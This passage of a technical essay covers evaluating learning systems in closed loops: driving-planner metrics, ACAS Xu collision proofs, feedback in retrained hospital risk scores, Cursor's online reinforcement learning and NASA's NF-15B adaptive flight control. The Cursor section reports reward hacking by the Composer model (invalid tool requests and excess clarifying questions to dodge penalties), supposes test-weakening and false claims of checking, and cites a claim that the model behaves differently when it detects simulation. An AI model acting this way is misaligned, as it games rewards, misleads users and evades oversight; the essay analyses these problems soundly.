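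The usefulness of a recorded-data score depends on what it measures. Older scores measure how far the planned path lies from the human's. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) compared scores for 83 planners and found almost no relation between this distance and closed-loop performance. A score based on collisions, road departures and progress accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in closed-loop scores. That rose to about 80 percent when the test added artificial starting points near the human's path, which give some indication of whether a planner can recover.

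Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, found a similar contrast in published results. NAVSIM's safety-based score ranked eight methods in nearly the same order as a closed-loop benchmark did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings). But one method, which had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, fell from third place on recorded data to fifth in closed loop. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop to overcautious, slow driving, but this is doubtful because the two methods that overtook this method had made even less progress on the recorded drives.

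The best evidence that tests on recorded data can predict performance in the loop comes from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained one family of models at different sizes on about 447,000 hours of driving. As the models got larger, their errors on recorded data and their failures in simulation both fell steadily. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or less progress than the human driver had. Earlier studies that found no link between recorded-data errors and simulation failures had compared models with different designs, training methods and sizes.

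These findings are compatible with the failed turns, because a score can rank models roughly correctly and still be a very poor guide to how often any of them will fail. Engineers can reasonably use recorded data to choose between versions of one design, but they need closed-loop tests to decide whether the chosen version is safe enough to release.

### Proving that aircraft will not collide

Unlike simulations, which can only sample the situations a system might meet, a proof can cover all of them, but it has to prove the property that matters. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) shows this for ACAS Xu, a system that helps uncrewed aircraft avoid collisions. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. Researchers then trained neural networks to reproduce an early version of the table in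 about a thousandth of the space.

The system has 45 networks, one for each combination of its previous advice (five options) and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network has six layers of 50 units and takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the *intruder*), the intruder's direction and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Once a second, the network for the current combination advises either no action or a turn to the left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

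Most proofs about these networks concern a single output, for example that the network advises a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) still uses the networks as a benchmark for a property of this type. Proving such a property does not show that two aircraft will miss each other, because the turn may come too late, or the system may change its advice a second later.

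Bak and Tran therefore worked backwards from collisions. They counted any state as a collision if the aircraft had no vertical separation and were within 500 feet (152 metres) of each other horizontally. To keep the number of cases finite, they *quantized* the system by adding a step that rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network receives them. On their first grid, the collision states fell into 1,267,200 groups.

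For each group, a program calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the system had given a particular piece of advice. It ran the networks on those earlier situations, kept only the ones in which the system would have given that advice, and went back another second. If this led to a situation in which the aircraft were more than 18.5 kilometres apart, beyond the system's range, the program had found a route from safety to a collision. If the search ran out of possible earlier situations without finding one, no such route existed for that group. Bak and Tran replayed the routes they found on the original networks, without rounding, to check that the collisions were real.

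The system was tested under easy conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every instruction exactly and at once, and an intruder that flew in a straight line at a constant speed. The search still usually found a collision within a minute.

In some cases the system's aircraft was too slow to get out of the way of a fast intruder. In another, the intruder was catching up from behind and the aircraft was already moving clear of its path, but the system advised a turn back into it. That collision would not have happened without the system. Evaluators commonly judge such systems by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without them over many simulated flights. A system can do well on that comparison and still cause some collisions.

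In a third case, the fault seems to lie at the boundary between the networks and the software around them. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switched from a gentle left turn to a sharp right one. At that moment the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, where its angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees even though it has hardly moved. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. A check of individual outputs could easily miss the fault, because it appears in the change from one second to the next.

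Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft meeting a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next considered only aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (305 to 366 metres per second, around the speed of sound). They proved that the quantized system avoids collisions for these aircraft at every intruder speed in its operating range. The proof took about 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It does not extend to the original networks, which lack the rounding step, and Bak and Tran found a collision with those networks at 294 metres per second, just below those speeds.

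They also ran random simulations for comparison, in 100 batches of 1.5 million each. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch found about 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged, it took about 14 batches to find one. Nearly all the collisions found involved a slow aircraft and a very fast intruder. In 150 million same-altitude simulations, the fastest aircraft to suffer a collision was flying at 138 metres per second, while the backward search found a same-altitude collision at 269. The simulations drew every speed and angle with equal probability, so these counts are a poor guide to the risk in real airspace. They show that a large random test can find some failures and still be misleading about where the others are.

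The networks reproduced an early prototype, so the study is not evidence that the finished ACAS Xu is unsafe. It is useful here because comparing the two kinds of proof shows that the networks could satisfy a sensible requirement on their outputs and still guide an aircraft into a collision.

### What closed-loop proofs can cover

Tools for proofs of this kind have improved. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024), on an annual competition between these tools, reports better results than the year before and speed-ups of up to tenfold on some problems. Four tools took part in the 2026 competition. The proofs still typically cover a fairly small network that controls a machine whose motion engineers can describe with equations.

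The main obstacle for Bak and Tran's method is the number of inputs to the network. The network's size matters less, because the program only runs the network and never analyses its weights. Five inputs rounded to a grid give millions of combinations, which a computer can check. A camera picture contains millions of numbers, and even two possible values for each would give far too many combinations. A proof about a car that steers by camera would also need a mathematical description of what the camera picks up from every position, in every kind of light and weather.

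Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that applying proofs directly to the largest general-purpose models faces severe scaling problems, and that engineers often cannot state precisely what such a model should do. They recommend proving properties of the smaller parts and interfaces around the model, and combining those proofs with tests and checks during operation.

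Any closed-loop proof depends on a description of everything else in the loop. For an aircraft, that includes how it turns, how often it receives advice, how quickly it responds, how wrong its sensors can be and what the intruding aircraft may do. A proof in which the intruder always flies straight does not cover an encounter in which it turns. An earlier analysis of a simpler version of the system allowed for sensor error, inexact turns and slow pilots, but only with both aircraft at fixed speeds.

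Bak and Tran also simplified their analysis by checking for collisions only once a second, which can miss some. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 366 metres per second each would cross the 305-metre-wide collision zone in less than half a second, so they could enter and leave it between checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to the time between checks, but would make the calculation more cautious.

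The proof also applies only to the exact weights in the description, so each retrained version needs a new proof. This is practical when a proof takes half an hour on a large server, but not under online learning.

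## Learning from data that the system itself has shaped

Periodic retraining adds a second closed loop, which runs through the training data. The system acts on a prediction, the action changes what happens, and the changed outcome becomes a training label for the next version. A steering error affects the next camera picture within a fraction of a second, but an error in this slower loop may appear only a year later, in a new version that has passed all its tests.

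Unlike a photo sorter, a hospital risk score almost inevitably shapes the data it later learns from, because its purpose is to help doctors prevent the outcome it predicts.

### A risk score that changes its own labels

Suppose a hospital uses a network to estimate each patient's risk of a dangerous complication, and flags anyone whose risk is above 30 percent. One group of patients has a 50 percent risk. The hospital flags them, doctors treat them all, and the treatment prevents 60 percent of the complications, so 20 out of every 100 now have the complication instead of 50. The hospital's records contain their test results and outcomes, but not that a flag prompted the treatment.

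When the hospital retrains the network on these records, the new version estimates the risk for such patients at 20 percent. That is below the threshold, so the hospital stops flagging them, doctors stop giving the extra treatment, and the risk returns to 50 percent. After the next retraining, the hospital flags them again.

| Version | Predicted risk | Flagged? | Complications per 100 patients |
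|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | Yes | 20 |
| 2 | 20 percent | No | 50 |
| 3 | 50 percent | Yes | 20 |
| 4 | 20 percent | No | 50 |

Every version fits its training data correctly, and a test on other records from the same period would confirm that. Version 2 fails because it estimates the risk of patients whom doctors have already treated, while the hospital uses it to decide whom to treat. Over many rounds, the hospital averages 35 complications per 100 of these patients, compared with 20 if it had kept version 1.

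Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, proved that repeated retraining can end in an oscillation like this one. Retraining can also settle on a score that predicts the risk remaining after doctors have acted on it. They consider plain retraining appropriate when nobody acts on the predictions, for example when a heart surgery score is used only to tell patients what to expect. Whether it is safe to retrain a network this way therefore depends on how its predictions are used.

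### When does repeated retraining settle?

The general theory comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. Let θ stand for a model's weights, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on that model's predictions. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss on one example z. Retraining then follows the rule

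θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ)

so each version is the best fit to the data that the previous version brought about. A model is at a *stable point* if it is the best fit to the data that it brings about itself. Retraining such a model changes nothing. The hospital with the 30 percent threshold has no stable point.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

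ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the model affects the data. If the weights move by a distance d, the data distribution moves by at most εd. γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upwards as the weights move away from their best values, and β is an upper bound on how fast the slope of the loss changes when the weights or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which the condition keeps below 1.

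The condition is easy to check for the hospital if the model has only one weight, the score s that it gives this group of patients. With squared error as the loss, γ and β both equal 2, so retraining converges if ε is below 1. Suppose the doctors drop the threshold and treat a share of the group equal to the score, such as half the group for a score of 0.5. The complication rate is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.6s) = 0.5 − 0.3s, so ε is 0.3. Successive versions of the model give scores of 0.5, 0.35, 0.395 and 0.382, approaching 0.385. With the threshold, lowering the score from 0.301 to 0.299 raises the complication rate from 20 to 50 percent, and no finite ε allows for that jump.

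A stable score can still be a bad one. At the stable score of 0.385, the doctors treat only 38 percent of a group in which everyone has an untreated risk of 50 percent, and about 38 in 100 have the complication. Perdomo and colleagues also define a *performative optimum*, the model with the smallest error on the data that result from its use. In this example the optimum is a score of 0.406, which hardly helps, because it also minimises prediction errors rather than complications. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) likewise object to stability as a goal because a stable score can lead doctors to choose a milder treatment than the patient's untreated risk would justify.

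The theorem also doesn't cover most neural networks, because their loss as a function of the weights has many dips and flat stretches, and so has no suitable γ. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if any one of the theorem's assumptions fails. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves, under different assumptions, the weaker result that retraining ends up near a stable point but not necessarily at it. This result also requires that the data not respond too strongly to the predictions.

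Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from several past versions of the model instead of only the latest data. But in the hospital with the threshold, simply pooling all past records would bring the score close to 30 percent, where it would keep crossing the threshold, and doctors would treat these patients in about two rounds out of three.

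### Evidence from medical models

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated the loop with records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days. The researchers simulated doctors acting on the predictions, varied how often they did so and how well the treatment worked, and changed the recorded outcomes to match. They set each model to a *sensitivity* of 90 percent, so that it caught 90 percent of the patients who had the event. They then compared the models' *specificity*, the share of the other patients for whom a model raised no alarm.

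A model that predicted deaths lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity after a single retraining, probably because the new training data contained many patients who looked gravely ill but survived thanks to the earlier alerts. Signs of severe illness therefore predicted death less well, and the model had to flag more patients to catch the same share of deaths.

The loop can also connect different models. When the researchers simulated the use of a kidney injury model and then trained a new model to predict deaths, the new model lost 8 to 15 percent of its specificity, because preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths. When two models ran side by side, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent. Testing either model alone would not have shown this, because the problem arises when acting on one prediction changes the patient's condition and makes the other prediction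 out of date.

These losses are simulated, and their size depends on assumptions about doctors and treatments that a real hospital can rarely check in advance. The study covered only yes-or-no predictions from tables of patient data. Still, it shows that one round of retraining, which hospitals normally use to repair a model, can do substantial damage under plausible conditions.

Scotland's health service has had to deal with the same problem in its SPARRA score, which estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors used version 3 from 2013 to 2023. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes version 4, whose developers used the records of about 5.8 million residents. Those records include patients whose doctors may have intervened because of a high version 3 score, so version 4 could underestimate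 the risk of similar patients. The developers suggest showing doctors the higher of the two scores, which makes the predictions slightly less accurate overall. This would work in the hospital example, because the higher of 50 and 20 percent would keep the patients flagged. However, it would also keep an old score in place after the patients' untreated risk had actually fallen. The developers did not measure how many patients version 4 alone would have missed.

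In all these cases the prediction prompts an action that prevents the outcome, but a prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. Its model gives a 9 percent chance to patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. After retraining, the model gives such patients a zero percent chance. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital's data can no longer show it.

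Ordinary monitoring would give no warning here, because the patients die as predicted. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) analyses models whose use causes harm even though they remain good at separating high-risk from low-risk patients after release. It also finds that a decline in this ability can be a sign that the model is helping.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated a decline in measured performance in a model that never changed. When the model's alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, its measured sensitivity was about 40 percent too low, and the measured share of its alerts that were correct was about 65 percent too low. A hospital that monitors only accuracy could therefore abandon a useful model and keep a harmful one.

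### Holdout groups, records and corrections

The most direct remedy is a *holdout group*, a random set of patients for whom the hospital calculates no score and whose doctors follow standard practice. Their outcomes show what happens without the model, so they provide sound labels for training the next version. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues stress that the hospital has to create this group deliberately. It can't use patients who received a score but no treatment, because those patients mostly have low scores.

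One paper estimated how many women to leave without a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy whose risk aspirin can reduce, so that their data can be used to update the score. A larger group makes the next version more accurate but leaves more women without a score. On synthetic data resembling the original study's, one method put the best size at about 10,300 women and another at about 13,300. Under a common assumption about how accuracy improves with more data, the best size grows only with the square root of the population, so a large health service needs to hold out only a small share of its patients.

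Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues defend withholding a useful score from some patients, arguing that a holdout group confines the harm to its own members, while a badly retrained score harms everyone. In the hospital example, with 10,000 patients at 50 percent risk, holding out 500 would cause 150 extra complications in each round, while plain retraining, with its alternating flags, would cause an average of 1,500. But keeping version 1 would cause none, so the argument for a holdout group depends on the old score becoming inaccurate for other reasons, such as changes in the population. Ansari and colleagues point out that withholding becomes harder to defend once doctors rely on a tool as part of standard care.

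Hospitals could instead record what doctors did in response to each score. Vaid and colleagues conclude that predictive models may not remain usable without records of their use. But *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) notes that most UK healthcare settings lack the digital systems to keep such records. Even complete records provide no comparison if doctors treat every patient above the threshold, because they contain no untreated patients with high scores. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, explain that the usual statistical method fails in this case because it relies on giving extra weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. They use randomised trials instead, and developed a way to use data from both the treated patients and the control group.

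If a hospital already knows how well the treatment works, it can correct the measured accuracy. Ansari and colleagues calculate the share of alerts that would have proved correct without the model as

observed share − (change in the overall event rate caused by the model) / (share of patients flagged)

Suppose the hospital flags 10 percent of its patients, and treatment lowers their risk from 50 to 20 percent. The model has then lowered the overall event rate by 3 percentage points, and the corrected share of flagged patients who have the event is 0.20 + 0.03/0.10 = 0.50, their true risk without treatment. The method's weak point is the estimate of the treatment's effect, which, unless it comes from a trial, depends on the untestable assumption that the hospital has accounted for every other difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also assumes that the model makes one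 prediction per patient and affects doctors only through its alerts.

Frequent model updates complicate even a trial. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) explains that earlier patients' outcomes change the model, which then changes the treatment of later patients. This violates the assumption in standard analyses that one patient's treatment has no effect on another patient's outcome.

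### A coding model that learns from its users

Cursor's retraining loop is much faster than a hospital's and can produce a new checkpoint every five hours. (Cursor has been called Grok Build since November 2026, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.) Its model, Composer, is an agent, meaning it reads files, runs commands and edits code for a programmer. The loop uses *reinforcement learning*, which gives each action a numerical reward and makes actions with high rewards more likely.

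*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its Composer model on user interactions. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current checkpoint, collecting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) per cycle. Cursor converts the responses into rewards and calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights. Before each release, it tests the model for lost abilities, using its own benchmark, CursorBench, among other tests.

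Speed matters because this kind of training works best on data from the checkpoint it is adjusting. Jackson and colleagues expect older data to increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In a test that gave different groups of users different versions of Composer 1.5, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response times fell by 10.3 percent. These are modest gains, reported without sample sizes or margins of error. Because the test involved real users, it is better evidence than a benchmark score. But the first two measures, like the training rewards, are based on user reactions, so a behaviour that earned rewards without helping anyone might also improve those measures.

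The hospital's retraining goes wrong because it ignores the score's effect on patients. Composer's training does account for the model's effect on users, because the rewards depend on what users do after Composer acts. But it reinforces whatever the data pipeline counts as a good reaction. This can lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model gets high rewards in ways its designers did not intend.

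An earlier Cursor model, Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, shows how much depends on the exact rewards. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains its training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average. Training therefore favours showing nothing whenever p is below 25 percent, as intended. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate, so they accepted about as many suggestions as before with fewer interruptions.

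When Cursor's model Composer uses a tool, for example to read a file, it has to write the request in a valid form. Cursor originally dropped examples with invalid requests from the training data. Suppose the reward is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and Composer has a 20 percent chance of completing a task. The average reward for a valid attempt is then −0.6, while an invalid request effectively gets zero because the example is dropped. Training made valid attempts at hard tasks less likely and never penalised invalid requests, so Composer began to produce invalid requests on tasks where it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid requests in the training data and giving them negative rewards.

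The other exploit was to ask questions instead of editing code. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and code it didn't write could not earn a penalty, so on risky tasks training favoured asking the user to clarify the request. Some of those questions were useful, but nothing in the reward would eventually make another question score worse than an edit. Jackson and colleagues write that the editing rate would have fallen steeply if they had not noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward.

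Both exploits depended on how Cursor collected and filtered data about its product's use, so neither would make sense for a model trained once and then frozen. Every step in that pipeline, from the recording software to the reward formula, can contain a loophole that the model will learn to exploit.

### Would users expose an exploit?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that learning from the live product increases the risk of reward hacking, but argue that it also makes the hacking harder to hide. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object if it isn't. If the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model, and each exploit reveals a flaw that developers can fix.

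The argument is sound for failures that a user notices quickly and blames on the assistant. Someone who asks for a bug fix and repeatedly gets a failed command will complain or leave. But the condition about the reward assumes most of what the argument is meant to show, since an exploit exists because the reward does not capture what users want.

Cursor's own examples also give the argument limited support. The company caught the excessive questions by monitoring the editing rate across all users, and does not mention complaints. An individual user would have had little reason to complain, because a clarifying question is often sensible. Only the combined data showed that Composer was asking too many. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they discovered the broken requests.

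Delayed harm would be even harder for users to expose. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security hole, or a fault that appears only when thousands of people use the program at once, may take months to surface. By then, the user will have kept the edit and the pipeline will have counted it as a success. The same applies to harm that falls on other people, such as a colleague who later has to maintain needlessly complicated code.

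Some exploits might even please users. A model could make a failing test pass by weakening it, or confidently report that it had checked something when it had not. A user who gives up on the product also stops sending dissatisfied messages, so losing unhappy users could make that measure look better. Cursor's argument would fail in these cases, though it has not reported any of them in Composer.

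The tests before each release offer some protection, but they cover known abilities and may not include the situations in which an exploit succeeds. They may also misrepresent how the model behaves in use. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one, and behaves differently in each.

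Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to improve as agents take on longer tasks, because users will then judge a finished result rather than a single edit. That should expose some failures that an hour's feedback misses, but not a security hole that the user never finds.

The remedies from medicine would suit Cursor's loop. The company could keep a random group of users on a frozen checkpoint and, after several months, compare them with other users on faults, security problems and cancelled subscriptions. This would raise fewer ethical problems than in a hospital, since the group would only miss some recent improvements. Cursor could also track measures that play no part in the reward and log every example that the pipeline discards. A sudden rise in discarded requests would have pointed to the first exploit. However, Cursor could release more than 140 checkpoints in a month, so such a slow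 comparison could evaluate the retraining process as a whole but not any single checkpoint.

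## Limiting the authority of a network that learns while operating

Cursor can test each new checkpoint before users get it, but online learning leaves no time for such a test. Engineers can instead set an *authority limit*, a bound on how far or how fast the network's output may move the system.

NASA used this approach on the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter. According to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026), NASA and Boeing ran the Intelligent Flight Control System programme from 1999 to 2009. In 2006, the programme began flying a network that learned online and corrected the controls.

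The aim was to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, cites an aircraft that crashed in 1984 after its wings moved to a new angle without the matching transfer of fuel, which made it too unstable for its control system. Engineers cannot collect training data on every kind of damage in advance, and a pilot in an emergency has no time to wait for a network to be retrained.

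### From the pilot's stick to the network's correction

In the NF-15B, the pilot's stick and pedals send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces (the movable panels that steer the aircraft). The computers first feed these signals into a *reference model*, a short set of equations for how a well-behaved aircraft would respond. In roll, the desired rate p follows

τ·dp/dt + p = K·s

where s is the sideways position of the stick, K sets how much roll rate each inch of stick demands, and τ sets how quickly the rate builds up.

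A conventional controller then works out how to produce the desired motion. It contains simplified equations for how the control surfaces affect the aircraft, and solves them for the surface positions that should give the right acceleration. Because the equations are not exact, the controller also measures the error e between the desired and actual rates of rotation, and adds a correction

U = Kₚ·e + Kᵢ·∫e dt + K_d·de/dt

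The terms respond to the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. They are enough for an undamaged aircraft, but damage can make the simplified equations badly wrong and leave large errors.

The network adds a further correction to reduce those errors. There are separate networks for pitch, roll and yaw. The pitch network has seven inputs: the pitch command, the pitch error, the accumulated pitch error, the roll command, the yaw command, the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and a constant. Its output is a weighted sum:

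N = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w₇b₇

If the same network ran alone on recordings of past flights, it would only produce a curve of suggested corrections. In the aircraft, it works in a closed loop, so its corrections affect the errors it learns from.

### How the weights change in flight

Eighty times a second, the research computer updates each weight according to

dw/dt = −G·(Z·b + L·|Z|·w)

Here b is the input that the weight multiplies, and G sets the speed of learning. Z is the learning signal, which combines the present error, the accumulated error and the change in error, much as U does. The product Z·b is large when an error occurs while the input is active, so a weight changes most when its input could help to correct the error. The sign of this term depends on whether the controller adds or subtracts the network's output. The term L·|Z|·w pulls the weight back towards zero, and pulls harder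 on larger weights. The rule needs no labelled examples because it uses the errors during the flight instead.

The engineers also restricted learning with dead zones and weight limits. A *dead zone* makes the learning rule ignore small errors, so the network does not constantly adjust to noise. To set the thresholds, the engineers flew a simulated healthy aircraft through moderately aggressive manoeuvres and added 20 percent to the errors they observed. A *weight limit* keeps a weight between a fixed minimum and maximum.

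### What carries over to deep networks

This network is tiny and nearly linear. It has no hidden layers, and NASA left out the products of inputs that the original design included, partly to speed up learning. Each weight therefore acts like an ordinary control setting. For example, making w₁ more negative has the same effect as raising the pitch controller's gain, which is how strongly it responds. Engineers could freeze the weights at values recorded in flight and analyse the aircraft with standard methods for linear systems.

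They could not do this with a deep network of millions of weights. The effect of each weight depends on the input and on many other weights, so engineers could infer little about the output from limits on individual weights. The usual proofs that weights stay bounded also rely on the output being a weighted sum. These proofs can still apply if engineers fix the hidden layers and train only the last layer in operation. Emami and colleagues say most research on neural flight control does this.

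Limits on the network's output are the easiest to apply to other networks, because they do not depend on what is inside the network. But they work only when the output's size and speed have known physical effects, as with a pitch command, and a sentence written by a language model has no comparable size or speed.

### Containing a runaway command

The network ran on a research computer with a single channel, while the flight control computers had four redundant ones. Larson, Burken and colleagues explain in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (2009) that using a single channel made the hardware and software simpler but riskier, because the research computer had no backup. The engineers therefore put the limits and safety monitors in the four-channel computers, where a failure of the research computer could not disable them.

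The worst failure the engineers considered was a *hardover*, a command that drives a control surface rapidly to one side and holds it there. One safety monitor compared measurements such as angle of attack, roll rate and acceleration with fixed limits, and returned the aircraft to conventional control if any measurement went outside them. In a simulated hardover that pitched the nose up, this monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, or six times normal gravity. By then the aircraft was already rotating, and the acceleration peaked at about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit, so the monitor never tripped, but the engineers considered the motion unacceptable.

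The monitor acted late because it measured the aircraft's motion, which lags behind the command. The engineers therefore added a *floating limiter*, which checks the network's command before the flight computers use it. In the same pitch test, it held the peak to about 2.3 g. It works separately on the pitch, roll and yaw commands:

1. When the network starts, the limiter places a window around the current command, with an upper and a lower boundary.
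2. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the control surfaces can move.
3. The window keeps moving to centre itself on the command, but only at a slow drift rate.
4. If the command keeps moving in one direction, it reaches the boundary. The limiter then passes on the boundary value, so the command can grow only at the drift rate.
5. At that moment, the limiter starts a timer and signals the network to stop learning.
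6. If the command is still at the boundary when the timer runs out, the flight computers disconnect the network and return to conventional control. The timer lasts 0.1 seconds for pitch and 0.25 seconds for roll and yaw. A command beyond a fixed maximum also disconnects the network.

Suppose the window extends 50 units either side of the current pitch command and drifts at 60 units per second, roughly NASA's settings. If a fault makes the command jump by 300 units, the limiter passes on 50 at once and 6 more over the next tenth of a second. The network is then disconnected, so the controls receive at most 56 of the 300 units.

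Stopping the network from learning is itself a safety measure. While the limiter holds back a command, the aircraft does not get the full correction, so the error remains. A network that kept learning would keep increasing its weights, even though larger weights could no longer help. Freezing the weights prevents this but does not undo a bad adjustment already made, so the limiter also needs to be able to switch to a trusted controller.

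Larson and colleagues tested the limiter by inserting hardovers at half-second intervals throughout simulated manoeuvres. In one test with faulty canards (small wings ahead of the main ones), the limiter reduced peak acceleration from 11 g to 2.5 g. It also kept the predicted load on the forward fuselage below 80 percent of the design limit, compared with more than 200 percent without it.

These results depended on careful tuning. The limiter was very tight before a simulated failure, changed its drift rate for three seconds afterwards, and then changed it again. The drift rates also depended on the type and size of the failure. The engineers knew these because they had chosen the failure, but they would not know them for real damage. In a few simulated cases, the limiter disconnected the network almost as soon as it started.

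Bosworth reports in *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, a set of slides on the project, that the only safety disconnections in flight followed very aggressive pilot inputs. The evidence that the limiter can stop a runaway command therefore comes from simulation. The limiter offers little protection against oscillation, because a command that swings back and forth inside the window never reaches a boundary.

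### Better stability, but weights that kept changing

NASA simulated damage in flight by changing how the canards responded to the angle of attack. A *canard multiplier* of 1 leaves their response unchanged, while a negative one reverses it and makes the aircraft less stable in pitch.

Bosworth measured the effect on the *phase margin*, the extra lag the control loop could tolerate before its own corrections caused a sustained oscillation. This lag is expressed in degrees, with 360 degrees equal to one full cycle of the oscillation.

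| Canard multiplier | Phase margin without learning | Phase margin with learning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.0 | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.5 | 17.4° | 46.3° |
| −1.75 | 12.4° | Not flown |

The network made almost no difference to the mildest failure, but at −1.5 it restored the phase margin to about the same level as in that case. With learning, it would also have taken a 44 percent drop in the gain around the control loop to make the aircraft unstable, compared with 18 percent without learning.

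The tolerance for delay improved less than the phase margin did, because with learning the loop responded to faster oscillations, in which the same number of degrees corresponds to a shorter delay. Dividing each margin by the frequency at which it applies gives a tolerable delay of about 0.15 seconds without learning and 0.21 seconds with it.

These figures describe the aircraft after a particular set of manoeuvres, ending with a *frequency sweep*, in which the pilot moved the stick back and forth at a range of speeds. Bosworth averaged each weight over the sweep and calculated the margins as if the weights had been constant.

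When the pilot repeated the sweep at a multiplier of −1.5 without resetting the network, the weights kept changing, and the weight on the pitch command, w₁, reached its limit of −0.5. The loop gain kept rising, which reduced the margin against fast oscillations and could eventually have set off vibrations in the airframe. Meanwhile, the aircraft followed the reference model more closely than before.

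The network was therefore improving as measured by the error, which its learning rule is designed to reduce. The rule does not measure the stability margin, so it would respond to a loss of margin only once oscillations had begun. Some of the error during the sweep arose because the aircraft could not keep up with the fastest stick movements, not because of the simulated damage. Pilots do not normally fly frequency sweeps, but Bosworth warns that gusts or a sudden manoeuvre to avoid a collision might have a similar effect.

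In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues attribute much of the growth to the choice of network inputs. One input included U, the conventional controller's correction, which depends on the same errors as the learning signal Z. U and Z therefore usually have the same sign. Their product is then positive whether the aircraft is rotating too fast or too slowly, so the weight tends to move in only one direction.

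Delay made this worse. Signals between the network and the flight computers took four or five cycles, or about 50 to 60 milliseconds, so some error remained whatever the network did. The weight grew in response, and the higher gain eventually caused oscillations, which produced more error and made the weight grow even faster.

### When a dead zone prevents a useful correction

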